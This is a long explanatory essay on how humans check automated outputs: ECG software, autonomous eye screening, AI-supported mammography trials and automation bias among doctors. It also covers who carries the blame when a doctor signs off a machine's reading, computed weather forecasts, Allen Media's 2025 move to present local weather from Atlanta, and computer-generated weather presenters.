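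A program can have a low error rate overall and still often be wrong when it reports an important rhythm. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 patients have atrial fibrillation, and a program recognises 48 of them but also reports it in 10 of the 950 others. The program is right about nearly 99% of patients, yet about one in six of its reports of atrial fibrillation is false. Real error rates depend on the program, the quality of the recording and the mix of patients, so a hospital needs to know them separately for each rhythm that would change a patient's treatment.

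The doctor who rereads the tracing can catch errors the software makes because it lacks context. She may see that the "fibrillation" is interference, compare the tracing with last year's, or know that the patient has a tremor from Parkinson's disease. But she usually sees the computer's statement before forming her own opinion. If the statement is "normal", she may look less carefully, and she is likely to miss subtle abnormalities that the software also missed.

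The signature may also come too late. An emergency doctor acts on the tracing as soon as it is printed, but a cardiologist may sign it hours later. In Baum and Laux's terms, the cardiologist is a gate for the final report but not for the treatment. When a patient has already received a blood thinner because of a false report, the cardiologist's correction helps only if somebody passes it on to the prescribing doctor.

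As with AI-drafted messages to patients, a hospital can see how much the doctor's check adds by comparing the computer's original statements with the signed versions and having a second doctor reread a sample of the tracings. The second doctor should read them with the computer's statement covered, because it may mislead her too.

### Eye screening without an eye specialist

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of blindness among working-age adults, and treatment works best early. Fewer than half of people with diabetes in the United States have the eye examinations doctors recommend. In 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, later renamed LumineticsCore, which diagnoses the condition from photographs without a clinician interpreting them. It was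 the first autonomous diagnostic AI system the agency had authorised.

The authorisation rested partly on a trial that Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten American primary care sites. Staff who had never photographed an eye took a four-hour course, then took two pictures of each patient's left and right eyes. The software prompted them to retake poor pictures and reported whether it had detected more than mild retinopathy. Certified photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes, and three expert readers graded them by majority vote.

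Of the 819 people with complete results, experts found more than mild disease in 198, and the software flagged 173 of them. It cleared 556 of the other 621. After a planned statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of people with more than mild disease whom it flagged) was 87.2%, and its specificity (the share of the others whom it cleared) was 90.7%. Both exceeded the targets the researchers had discussed with the FDA, 85% and 82.5%, although the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity went as low as 81.8%. IDx, which makes the software, funded the study and is listed among the researchers' affiliations, but an outside contractor kept the results from the company until the end.

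A sensitivity of 87% means that about one person in eight with the disease got a false all-clear. Specialists miss cases too. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, judged by the same standard. These studies had different patients, so they do not show that the software is better than a specialist, but they are a reason not to assume it is worse.

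A patient with a false alarm sees an eye specialist, who finds nothing seriously wrong and sends them home, but a patient with a false all-clear is told to come back in a year, and nobody rereads the pictures in the meantime. Specialists can therefore correct the software's errors only for patients it has flagged, and only if those patients go to the appointment.

The software also checks for only one disease. The expert readers noticed that 11 of the 819 participants had an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the software cleared six of them. It also cleared 13 of the 26 people who had deposits or thinning that can accompany macular degeneration, another disease that damages sight. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the 819 might have had glaucoma and gone without a referral. They also note that the evidence for screening people for these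 other diseases is weaker. Still, an eye examination is also a chance to notice other diseases, and patients may not realise that this test doesn't look for them.

### What the clinic still has to do

Somebody must take a usable picture, tell the patient the result and arrange a referral. The trial tested only the picture-taking, because clinic staff never saw the software's results. They got usable pictures from about 96% of patients, but nearly a quarter of patients first needed drops to widen their pupils.

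Clinics have found this harder in routine use. Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026), in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, reviewed six studies that compared screening with and without AI. In one American programme that used IDx-DR without eye drops, 35% of images were ungradable, compared with 29% in another American programme and 58% in a Thai one, both using software other than IDx-DR. Patients whose images cannot be graded still need an examination, so a clinic that skips the drops to save time may refer people because of bad photographs.

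The easier test reaches more people. Johns Hopkins Medicine, a health system in Maryland, began installing autonomous eye screening in some of its primary care sites in 2020. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* compares those sites with the rest, using the records of more than 17,000 patients. From 2019 to 2021, the share of patients who had their yearly eye test rose by 7.6 percentage points more at sites with the software than at the others. Among Black patients, it rose by 12.2 points at sites with the software and fell by 0.6 points at the others. The health system did not choose the sites at random, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap, although the researchers adjusted for some of these.

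A test prevents blindness only if patients with the disease then get treatment. In principle, an autonomous system helps here too, because staff can tell patients the result before they leave. Wolf and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*. They randomly assigned 164 people with diabetes in Baltimore, aged 8 to 21, either to an AI eye examination during a clinic visit or to a referral to an eye specialist with an explanation of why it mattered. All 81 people in the AI group completed an examination, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group.

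The researchers also compared how many people saw an eye specialist afterward, and reported 64% against 22%. The 64% refers to 16 of the 25 patients whom staff had just told that they had signs of disease, but the 22% refers to everyone in the referral group, most of whom had no reason to think anything was wrong. People who have just learned that their eyes may be damaged would probably be more likely to book an appointment, regardless of who or what read the picture.

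A retina specialist also reread every image in the trial, because the FDA had not cleared the system for people under 22. Judged against the specialist's reading, the software found every case but had a specificity of only 78.9%, which implies that about 15 of its 25 positive results were false alarms. The patients with false alarms got an immediate result that worried them unnecessarily, and the coordinator who explained it to them could not have known it was wrong.

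Leigh and colleagues describe a cleaner test of the effect of speed, the RAIDERS trial in Rwanda. Its researchers used AI to identify 275 people who needed a referral and randomly chose when to tell them. One group got a colour-coded report at once, while the other waited three to five days for a human grader and then heard by text message and phone. Of those told at once, 51.5% attended their referral, compared with 39.6% of those who waited. The difference was barely statistically significant, so the true benefit may be much smaller than 12 percentage points.

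In a larger trial in Tanzania, 2,378 people attended diabetic eye screening across 24 hospitals. The International Centre for Eye Health in London, whose researchers worked on the trial, summarises it in *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*. Among people who needed a specialist, 35.9% of those screened with AI saw one within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of those in the usual service. They also went sooner, after an average of 10.9 days instead of 36.9. But people in the AI group also heard their result face to face from a health worker who counselled them on the spot, while the usual service phoned people weeks later. The difference therefore combines the effects of a fast result and a conversation, so it doesn't show how well the software would work if it only printed the result.

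Across all six studies, Leigh and colleagues estimate that patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend a referral after AI-assisted screening, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.18 to 3.03. They rate the certainty as low because the studies differed greatly and several added reminders, scheduling calls or education. They also note that a human grader could give an immediate result if the clinic had one. Software can make it practical to discuss results promptly, but a member of staff still has to talk to the patient. Even in the Tanzanian trial's more successful group, almost two-thirds of the people who needed a specialist had not seen one after eight weeks.

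### One radiologist or two in breast screening

A screening mammogram is an X-ray of the breasts of a woman with no symptoms. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each one, because a second reader finds some cancers that the first missed. But most mammograms are normal, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether a screening programme could reserve the second reading for the women most likely to have cancer.

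Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Software called Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of examinations received each score. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each mammogram that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they first read the images unaided and then turned on marks that the software had placed on suspicious areas. They were told to recall the 1% of women with the highest scores for further tests, except where the alarm was obviously false. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

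Radiologists made every final decision. They could clear a woman with a high score or recall one with a low score, and a reader with doubts could send the case to a meeting of two radiologists. The software determined how much human attention each mammogram initially received. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience in breast imaging could read alone.

The trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women at four Swedish sites between April 2021 and December 2022. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on medical diagnosis, reports that across all of these women, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.0 in the comparison group, while radiologists carried out about 44% fewer readings.

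A programme with fewer human readers might find more harmless cancers while missing dangerous ones, so finding more cancers at screening does not show that nothing was lost. The researchers therefore followed the women to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if there is no next one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final count in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the comparison group had 1.76. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both.

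The researchers decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. The best estimate was 12% fewer, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial met that limit but did not prove a reduction. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), though the researchers present this only as a description. As Sánchez notes, MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. All the readings took place at one hospital unit, with one make of X-ray machine and one AI product.

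The trial tested several changes together, so it cannot show whether the extra cancers detected came from the marks on the images, the visible score, the instruction to recall the top 1%, or some combination. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 meta-analysis, suggests that sorting alone does not explain them. Across studies that used AI to sort mammograms, cancer detection was almost unchanged (a ratio of 1.02) and recalls fell by 11%. The researchers in those studies had set their thresholds to keep detection at its previous level. Two American studies that showed AI marks to a single reader found 31% more cancers, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a small fall.

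Screening programmes elsewhere have reported similar gains in ordinary use. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens in Denmark when AI supported the readers, and that a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither study assigned women at random, so differences between the women or the radiologists may explain some of the gain.

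In MASAI, a single radiologist reads the mammograms that the software rates as lower risk, and this list is unusually monotonous. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same software in which 87% to 90% of the cancers that screening detected had a score of 10. If that held in the trial, a radiologist reading the remaining mammograms would see roughly one cancer in every 1,100 to 1,500. Mackworth's experiments, which Bainbridge cited on the limits of human attention, suggest that a radiologist would have trouble with such a list. The trial's overall results were good despite this. But a second radiologist used to read these mammograms too, and if the software now misses a cancer, the only remaining safeguard is one person whom the score has encouraged not to expect one.

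In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without knowing the AI's result, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes. If the AI's score exceeded a set threshold, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The software could not influence the radiologists' first opinions, so they were less likely to repeat its errors. However, each mammogram still needs two radiologists, and saving the second reading was a large part of MASAI's appeal.

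### How doctors respond to a machine's answer

A doctor's ability to improve a machine's reading depends partly on noticing when it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Sánchez's review includes an experiment that measured this bias among people reading mammograms, and another that tracked readers' eye movements. In these studies, accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong or the AI had missed a cancer, and the readers would have done better on those cases without it.

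Experience and training are the usual remedies, and MASAI relied on experience in its rule about who could read alone. Sánchez also describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled doctors trained in AI literacy. He treats all this evidence as preliminary because it comes from single studies or weak designs. Experimenters also usually plant more wrong answers than a good system would produce, and the doctors know that no patient will be harmed. The results show that doctors can accept a machine's wrong answers, but not how often this happens in a working clinic.

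AI support may help overall even if it misleads doctors on some cases. In a trial of 685 patients, software that highlighted possible growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. Most of the extra growths were small. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a study of mammograms in which the gain was smaller. AI support raised readers' sensitivity from 83% to 86% and specificity from 77% to 79%, with almost no change in reading time. The same software working alone did better than 61% of 101 radiologists, so its reading might have been the best available for some readers.

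The evidence is different when a doctor has to diagnose a patient from many kinds of information. Sánchez reports a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases with or without the language model GPT-4. Those who could use it scored 76% and those who could not scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model on its own scored 92%. The doctors evidently did not get the full benefit of the tool, and may have ignored its correct answers or asked it about only part of the case.

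This result does not show that hospitals should remove the doctor, because the researchers had already written up the cases and chosen which symptoms, test results and details of the patient's history to include. In a clinic, a doctor makes those choices while talking to the patient, and a model can only work with what the doctor reports. Sánchez also found no other trial of this kind, and AI companies have since released better models than the one it tested. Better models may widen the gap between how well a model does alone and how well doctors do with it, unless doctors also learn when to rely on it.

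Doctors who follow wrong advice need to be more sceptical of the machine, while those who reject correct advice need to be less so. Telling doctors to "use their own judgement" helps with neither problem, because they need some sign of which cases the machine gets wrong. Sánchez recommends that clinicians form their own view before consulting the system, and then verify any disagreement. Radiologists in MASAI partly followed this order, reading first without the machine's marks but with its score already visible.

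Doctors may also become worse at checking over time, as Bainbridge predicted plant operators would. In one study, doctors' detection rate in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely. The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so other changes, such as a different mix of patients, may have contributed. If AI use contributed to the fall, a hospital cannot assume that the doctors who now sign off an AI reading will still be able to judge one in ten years.

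### Whether a signature adds safety or assigns blame

A doctor's sign-off can make a test safer in several ways. The doctor may have information about the patient that the machine lacks, she can ask for the test to be repeated, and she can answer the patient's questions afterwards. Putting her name on the report also gives her a personal reason to check it properly. This takes skill, time and authority. Radiologists in the MASAI trial had all three, as does a cardiologist who reads each tracing before looking at the machine's printed statement.

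Critics can accept all of this and still say that the signature mainly serves to assign blame. Hospitals usually buy the machine to save time, so they seldom give doctors extra time to check its readings. If a doctor signs hundreds of tracings and misses one wrong statement, the record shows that she approved it. She can then become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame in place of the company that supplied the software. A court might still hold the company or the hospital responsible, and the outcome varies between countries.

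*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the manufacturer of IDx-DR, an autonomous eye screening system, accepts contractual liability in place of the clinicians, an arrangement the article calls innovative but exceptional. This places the cost of wrong readings on the company that can improve the software. It also suits primary care doctors, who may not feel able to judge a photograph of the retina. If a clinic required such a doctor to sign every result, she would be approving readings she could not assess. Her signature would not be a real safeguard, and it might give the manufacturer an argument for passing some of the blame to her.

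Manufacturer liability also has gaps. It covers the reading, but the clinic still has to take the photograph, tell the patient and arrange the referral, and a patient may lose vision because nobody made a phone call. A contract between the manufacturer and the clinic does not by itself stop a patient from suing the clinic. Compensation also does little for someone who has gone blind after a false all-clear, so the clinic still needs to warn patients that a negative result can be wrong and that the test looks for only one disease.

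A doctor who signs off one result at a time can notice that a warning looks wrong for her patient, but she cannot calculate the system's error rate. Sánchez describes a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using when outside researchers tested it on new patients. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Routine use had not revealed this poor performance. To find such failures, somebody has to collect the results for thousands of patients and compare them with what happened later, as the MASAI researchers did with interval cancers.

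A hospital that relies on doctors' signatures could therefore split the checking into two jobs. The doctor who signs would look for anything unusual about the patient, and a separate team would track how often the machine and the doctors are wrong, including in cases where they agreed. The team would need the power to change the threshold or switch the software off, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for the system as a whole, even though a named doctor was responsible for each result.

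## Weather presenters and the computed forecast

A television weather presenter usually delivers a forecast that others have worked out, much as a doctor phones a patient with a laboratory's result. Computers do most of the calculation, forecasters check and adjust the forecast, and the presenter tells people what it means for their day. In January 2025 an American company tried to move the presenting from its local stations to a studio in Atlanta, but reversed the decision at several stations within a week. Some publishers and broadcasters have gone further and put a computer-generated presenter on screen.

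### From observations to a forecast

A forecast starts with measurements from weather stations, balloons, ships, aircraft, radar and satellites. Some are wrong, and there are gaps in coverage, especially over the oceans. Software filters out suspect readings, fills the gaps and blends the result with an earlier forecast to estimate the state of the whole atmosphere at one moment. Meteorologists call this step data assimilation. *The Evolving Role of Humans in Weather Prediction and Communication* (Stuart, Hartfield and colleagues, 2022) describes it as mostly automated, because people would struggle to check so much data.

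A physical model then divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid of boxes and uses the laws of physics to calculate the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each box a short time later. It repeats the calculation until it reaches the end of the forecast, which may be ten days away or more. The model can only approximate anything much smaller than a box, such as a single shower cloud in a global model.

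Small errors in the starting estimate grow as the calculation proceeds, so weather centres run the model many times from slightly different starting conditions, producing a set of runs called an ensemble. If 40 of 50 runs predict rain in a town on Thursday, a forecaster has good reason to call rain likely. If the runs disagree widely, she knows to give a less specific forecast. Statistical formulas can then correct a model's regular errors, such as predicting night temperatures that are too high in a particular valley.

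AI models learn from records of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to lead to the next, instead of using the equations. The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, is developing one called FastNet with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national centre for data science and AI. Derek Brockway, who has presented the weather on the BBC for nearly 30 years, interviewed people at both organisations for *Could AI cost me my job as a weather forecaster?* Kirstine Dale, the Met Office's chief AI officer, told him that AI is "tens of thousands of times faster" and needs a fraction of the computing power. She thought it could produce forecasts for a single postcode.

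AI models have more trouble with rare events, because the records contain few examples to learn from. Scott Hosking of the Turing Institute told Brockway that AI predicts the tracks of cyclones surprisingly well but still needs to improve at predicting the intense rain that causes flash floods. Climate change adds to the difficulty by making past weather a poorer guide to the future. Dale therefore expects forecasters to keep using physical models for extreme weather and for checking AI forecasts.

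### What forecasters still change

A Met Office forecaster starts from the computer's forecast and compares it with the weather outside. The Met Office's *What do meteorologists do?* gives the example of a day with more cloud than the model predicted. The cloud keeps the day cooler, so the night may also be colder than forecast, and fog may form at airports and on roads. The next morning, the sun has to clear the fog before it can warm the air, which may alter that day's clouds and showers. A forecaster who notices the extra cloud at noon can adjust the next day's forecast too.

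Forecasters also compare models from several countries and are more confident when the models agree. In borderline cases, such as whether rain will turn to snow, they can use simple equations that predate modern computer models and need only current readings such as temperature and humidity.

The value of this corrective role depends on how often the corrections are right. Stuart and colleagues, a group of 18 meteorologists and one engineer who studies how people work with computers, accept that automated tools may surpass human skill. Forecasters in the US National Weather Service and Air Force still choose which model to start from and then edit its maps, but the group expects that as models improve, forecasters will edit them only for high-impact events. It also asks whether editing an automated forecast counts as forecasting.

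The group considers a future in which people mainly develop the software, check its results and deal with its users. Its consensus is that people will do more than that, particularly in communicating forecasts and helping others make decisions. The consensus came from webinars and panel discussions within the profession, so it is stronger evidence of what forecasters do now than of how many the world will need.

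Weather organisations already automate much of their forecasting. *The changing role of operational meteorologists* (Sturrock and Griffiths, 2020) describes how Australia's Bureau of Meteorology moved from a labour-intensive process to a largely automated one, which meteorologists modify when they judge it necessary. At The Weather Channel, an American television network, forecasters have worked in what Stuart and colleagues call a "human over the loop" arrangement. Observations and model output flow through a database, and forecasters use filters to edit areas of the map. The forecasters seem closer to Baum and Laux's "switch" than to a "gate", since the data flow whether or not anyone edits them.

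A weather service can measure what forecasters' edits add by saving each unedited forecast and comparing both versions with the weather that followed. The average error may hide the benefit, however. Suppose a forecaster changes the overnight temperature by one degree on 10 nights out of 100. If the change reduces the error by a degree on seven nights and increases it by a degree on the other three, the average error falls by only 0.04 degrees. That hardly seems enough to justify the forecaster's salary, unless the roads froze on one of the seven nights and the model had not predicted it.

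Some of the benefit may also come from timing. A forecaster at noon has seen the morning's weather, while the latest model run may have started from measurements several hours old. A fast AI model rerun every hour with new measurements would remove part of this advantage, even if it was no better at predicting the weather.

### Presenting as a separate job

A person can present a good forecast without being able to make one. In the early decades of American television, many stations had announcers and entertainers present the weather, and David Letterman did so in Indianapolis before he became a talk-show host. The American Meteorological Society began giving qualified broadcasters a seal of approval in the late 1950s, but presenters do not need one to appear on air. Many local stations now employ trained meteorologists who adjust the forecast and present it, so a company that removes its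 presenters may also lose its forecasters.

Presenters serve several secondary functions. They have only two or three minutes on air, so they must choose what to cover, and in a dull week with one icy night they can spend most of that time on the ice. They explain what the numbers mean locally by naming the road that usually floods or saying that the rain will arrive as school ends. They convey urgency through their tone of voice or by interrupting another programme. Viewers may also trust a presenter they have watched for years, because the forecasts have usually been right or because the face is familiar. When a tornado is close, a presenter can stay on air, follow it on radar and name the next town in its path.

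A weather presenter serves mostly as an interface between the computed forecast and the public. During live coverage of dangerous weather, presenters can also learn from officials and viewers about damage and shortages that no weather model predicts.

### Allen Media's plan to present local weather from Atlanta

Byron Allen's company, Allen Media Group, bought The Weather Channel in 2018 for $300 million. It also owned local television stations, mainly in smaller markets, from Tupelo in Mississippi to Honolulu. On January 18, 2025, it announced that The Weather Channel's studios in Atlanta would supply those stations with local weather coverage. Allen Media Group's *The Power of The Weather Channel Is Coming* promised quicker updates and better reporting of severe weather from a team under Carl Parker, a 20-year veteran of the channel. Some local meteorologists would move to Atlanta to join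 the team. The company said its tests had been successful but published no results from them.

Kevin Orpurt, the chief meteorologist at WTHI in Terre Haute, Indiana, had been on television for more than 40 years when he and a colleague announced on air that they were losing their jobs. Some viewers had heard the news the day before. Reilly's CNN report, *Local TV meteorologists deliver tearful farewell as stations replace staff*, also quotes Christina Burkhart, who had recently left WJRT in Flint, Michigan. She wrote on Facebook that regional meteorologists in Atlanta would prerecord segments for each station and cover severe weather live.

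Michigan Public's *Local meteorologists could face layoffs amid new initiative with The Weather Channel* reported that the company would not publicly explain how the plan would affect local meteorologists, so reporters relied on insiders. A person familiar with the plan told Reilly that it would affect at least 50 meteorologists. Burkhart put the figure at nearly 100, and The Desk's *Allen Media reverses plan to lay off some TV meteorologists* put it at more than 100. The company listed 27 stations in 21 markets, TV Technology's *Allen Media Replaces Local Meteorologists With Weather Channel Weathercasters* counted 28 stations, and Burkhart referred to just over 20, which may be a count of markets.

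The estimates of how many jobs were affected are closer than they look. WCRZ (2025), a Flint-area radio station, confirmed that three meteorologists at WJRT had learned they would lose their jobs. Three people in each of 21 markets would come to 63, and five would come to 105. Some reports may also have counted people transferring to Atlanta, and others only dismissals.

Allen Media's supporters and critics explained the plan differently. A person close to the company told Axios (*Allen Media overhaul of TV weather operations kicks up viewer storm*, 2025) that extreme weather was becoming more frequent and severe and that television needed new ways to present it. The Atlanta studios could surround a presenter with a simulated flood or tornado. Government Technology described the plan as part of a trend of media companies centralising work to save money as their audiences shrink. Both explanations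 could be true, since a small station probably could not afford such a studio but 27 stations could share one.

Viewers in Tupelo petitioned to save the jobs of the weather team at their station, WTVA, and six state senators drafted a resolution asking the company to reconsider. Advertisers also objected. By January 22, staff had heard that the company would "no longer hub the weather from Atlanta", according to *KWWL owners reportedly backing off plans to use Weather Channel meteorologists* (Lang, 2025), a report for an Iowa radio station. Lang's sources inside the company attributed the change to a revolt by local and national advertisers, while WTVA credited its viewers. The two explanations are hard to separate because advertisers pay to reach viewers and have reason to worry if those viewers are angry.

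The Desk named six stations where managers learned that the layoffs were on hold: WTVA, WAAY in Huntsville, Alabama, KWWL in eastern Iowa, WSIL in southern Illinois, and KEZI and KDRV in Oregon. But Allen Media had not fully abandoned the plan. WAAY wrote that the company had decided to "postpone the full implementation", and WTVA understood that it had "mostly" reversed the decision, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025). NewscastStudio's *Allen Media confirms weather hub plan while downplaying effect on local forecasting* (2025) carried an update describing the reversal as complete. The Desk reported that the Atlanta hub was still going ahead and that it was unclear whether meteorologists who had already lost their jobs would return. On January 28, Axios reported that the company still intended to carry out its plan over the following year and was already offering some local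 meteorologists jobs in Atlanta.

### What happened to the stations afterwards

The reversal did not restore employees' confidence that their jobs were safe. Matt Laubhan, WTVA's chief meteorologist for 14 years and its best-known forecaster, was so popular that the nearby city of Smithville had named a road after him. He kept his job but began to think about working for himself, and he left within about six months of the reversal. In July 2025 he started an online service called Mississippi Live Weather. "If I'm fireable, anybody's fireable," he told Elizabeth Hewitt for Columbia Journalism Review's *Meet the Meteorologists Leaving Broadcast Behind* (2026).

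Other stations changed owners. Yellowhammer News' *WAFF-TV owner Gray Media buys WAAY-TV from Byron Allen group* reports that Allen Media began selling stations in June 2025. In August, Allen Media agreed to sell some to Gray Media, another large owner of local stations. Gray Media (2026) announced on May 1, 2026 that it had completed the $171 million purchase, which covered ten markets. TV Technology's *Gray Media Closes Purchase of 10 Allen Media Group Stations* counts one main station in each market, while NewscastStudio's *Gray closes deal to buy Allen Media Group stations in midwest, south* (2026) counts 15 by including smaller outlets such as low-power stations. Gray now owns WTVA, WAAY and WSIL, three of the six stations that had won a reprieve, as well as Orpurt's former station in Terre Haute.

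Gray's ownership might protect local presenters, or it might reduce their number in a different way. When Allen Media announced its plan, a meteorologist at a Gray station in Tennessee wrote that his company was still hiring and showed no sign of doing the same. But Gray already had a station in seven of the ten markets, including Huntsville, where it owned WAAY's competitor WAFF. One weather team could serve both stations in those markets. Viewers would still have a presenter who knew the area, but they could no longer choose between two.

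Allen Media still owned 18 stations after the sale, and in September 2026 it renewed the agreements that keep seven of them with the ABC network, according to Radio & Television Business Report's *Allen Media Reups With Disney On ABC Affiliations* (2026). The Oregon stations KEZI and KDRV had announced the removal of their local meteorologists and then kept them. *A Change in the Weather at Allen Media?* (2026), a post on the television industry blog FTVLive, reports that the company then did not renew the contracts of some of them. It adds that executives have since told staff that they plan to phase out the regional meteorologists at The Weather Channel and bring local ones back. The post relies on unnamed insiders at stations with poor morale, so its claims need confirmation.

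### Local knowledge, familiarity and warnings

Allen Media planned to replace local presenters with professional meteorologists in Atlanta who would also have worked from computed forecasts, so viewers were not objecting to a machine. The main differences were that the Atlanta presenters would be far away, know less about each area and be strangers to most viewers. The case comes close to isolating the value of local knowledge and familiarity, but the plan also replaced some live segments with recorded ones, and many people were angry about the layoffs themselves.

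The protests also began before the new service had reached most of the stations, so they reflect what viewers expected to lose, which may differ from what they would have missed after six months. Allen Media could have learned more by moving weather broadcasts to Atlanta for a few markets, keeping local presenters in similar ones, and comparing audiences and complaints.

A presenter can remain familiar to viewers while her local knowledge goes out of date. KWWL's general manager told The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper, that the company might offer selected local meteorologists jobs in Georgia, from which they would still cover their home area. Viewers would have kept a familiar face with years of local knowledge. But a presenter in Georgia cannot see Iowa's weather for herself or visit a damaged street, and her knowledge of the area would gradually become outdated. Reilly's source said that Atlanta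 staff would travel to some weather events. That would help with a hurricane forecast days ahead, but not with a tornado that forms in an afternoon.

Supporters of local presenters argue that people respond to a warning faster when it comes from someone they know. In March 2023 a tornado hit Amory, Mississippi, and badly damaged Jenny Hutson's home. She told Axios that her family had gone to a community shelter because Laubhan had said exactly where the storm was heading, and that his forecast had saved lives. Matt Chisolm, another WTVA viewer, said that a storm's path "feels more real" when a forecaster describes it using local schools and churches. Many homes in the area have no storm shelter, so a family that hesitates may not have time to reach a public one.

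These accounts are plausible, but they cannot show how much familiarity mattered. Hutson received a warning, precise information about the storm's path and advice from a presenter she knew, all at once. She might have left just as quickly if a stranger had named the same streets. Software could supply the same directions, but that would not be enough if she needed to hear them from Laubhan.

An experiment could separate these effects by showing residents the same tornado warning in four versions, from a familiar or an unfamiliar presenter and with or without local landmarks, and asking what they would do and how soon. People do not always act in a real storm as they say they would in a survey, so the researchers could also interview residents after actual warnings about who they had listened to and when they took shelter. Even then, people who watch a local presenter may differ from those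 who do not. They may be older, for example, or more worried about the weather.

Trust can also do harm when the presenter is wrong, because a viewer who relies on one presenter may ignore an official warning that the presenter plays down. People should trust a presenter as much as the forecasts deserve, and a presenter can help by explaining how certain each forecast is and admitting when an earlier one failed. Zach Stanford, a former emergency management official in Oklahoma, told NPR that people trust local meteorologists because they know their science and belong to the community. Only their knowledge of the science is a reason to expect accurate forecasts, but belonging to the community may still make people listen.

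### Computer-generated presenters

A computer-generated presenter removes the human as well as the local connection. In October 2023 the regional publisher National World introduced one on its London news site, London World. *National World debuts AI-generated weather presenter on London site* (Maher, 2023) describes two daily bulletins published under the name "AI Newsroom". Each had a short, formulaic text about the weather over the next few days and a video of an unnamed artificial figure reading it aloud. Maher thought it was the first attempt by a British publisher to combine an artificial presenter with a script written by AI.

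The bulletins provided few of a presenter's secondary functions. The figure had no reputation because it had no name or past forecasts. A daily recording also could not respond to events. On the day Maher's article appeared, Storm Babet was causing harm and disruption, and several National World sites in Scotland and northern England led with stories written by reporters. The publisher was therefore using people to cover dangerous weather and software for routine forecasts, although Maher does not suggest that it planned this division.

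National World's chairman had told investors three months earlier that the company was changing its operations to focus on automation. Maher reports no audience figures, so we know that a publisher can produce such a bulletin but not whether Londoners wanted it. If the bulletin was cheap to produce, it could be worthwhile even with a small audience. London World was not replacing a popular presenter, so it had much less to lose than a station like WTVA.

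Other artificial presenters have not lasted long. Britain's Press Association launched a virtual newsreader called Ananova in 2000 and described it as the world's first. A Kuwaiti news site made headlines in April 2023 with a computer-generated newsreader called Fedha, but by October Maher could not find it in the site's current output. Companies in India, China and Greece have also launched artificial newsreaders. Novelty may bring attention for a few weeks, after which a publisher that only wanted attention may have no reason to continue.

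Aidan McGivern, a Met Office meteorologist, told Brockway that people want presenters they trust and that "no one wants an AI version of Derek". Both men present or explain the weather for a living, so they have an interest in that being true. McGivern's argument is also stronger for a presenter viewers already know than for presenters in general, because viewers who would resent a copy of Brockway may not mind an artificial voice reading the forecast for a town that never had its own presenter.

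A fair comparison would give people the same forecast from a human presenter and an artificial one, then test what they remember, believe and plan to do. It should also vary whether viewers are told which presenter is artificial, because the stated source affected people's trust in the medical answers that Shekar and colleagues tested. If the same pattern held for weather, viewers might find an artificial presenter convincing until the broadcaster labelled it, though they may react differently to a face on a screen.

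A convincing artificial presenter could also mislead viewers about who is responsible. Viewers may see a calm face and assume that someone has considered the risk of flooding, when no forecaster has looked at the bulletin. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues call this false human presence skeuomorphic humanity, though here the face is artificial too. A broadcaster could reduce the problem by naming the forecast's source and the time of its last update, and by sending viewers to a live human presenter during severe warnings.

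### The case for the weather app

Many people already get their weather without a presenter. A phone can show an hourly forecast for the user's exact location at any time. When the US National Weather Service issues a tornado warning, phones in the affected area can sound an alarm. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution lists apps and social media among the reasons stations like Allen Media's are losing viewers. On this view, the company was trying to save money on a service that fewer people use each year, and its critics were defending the habit of watching it.

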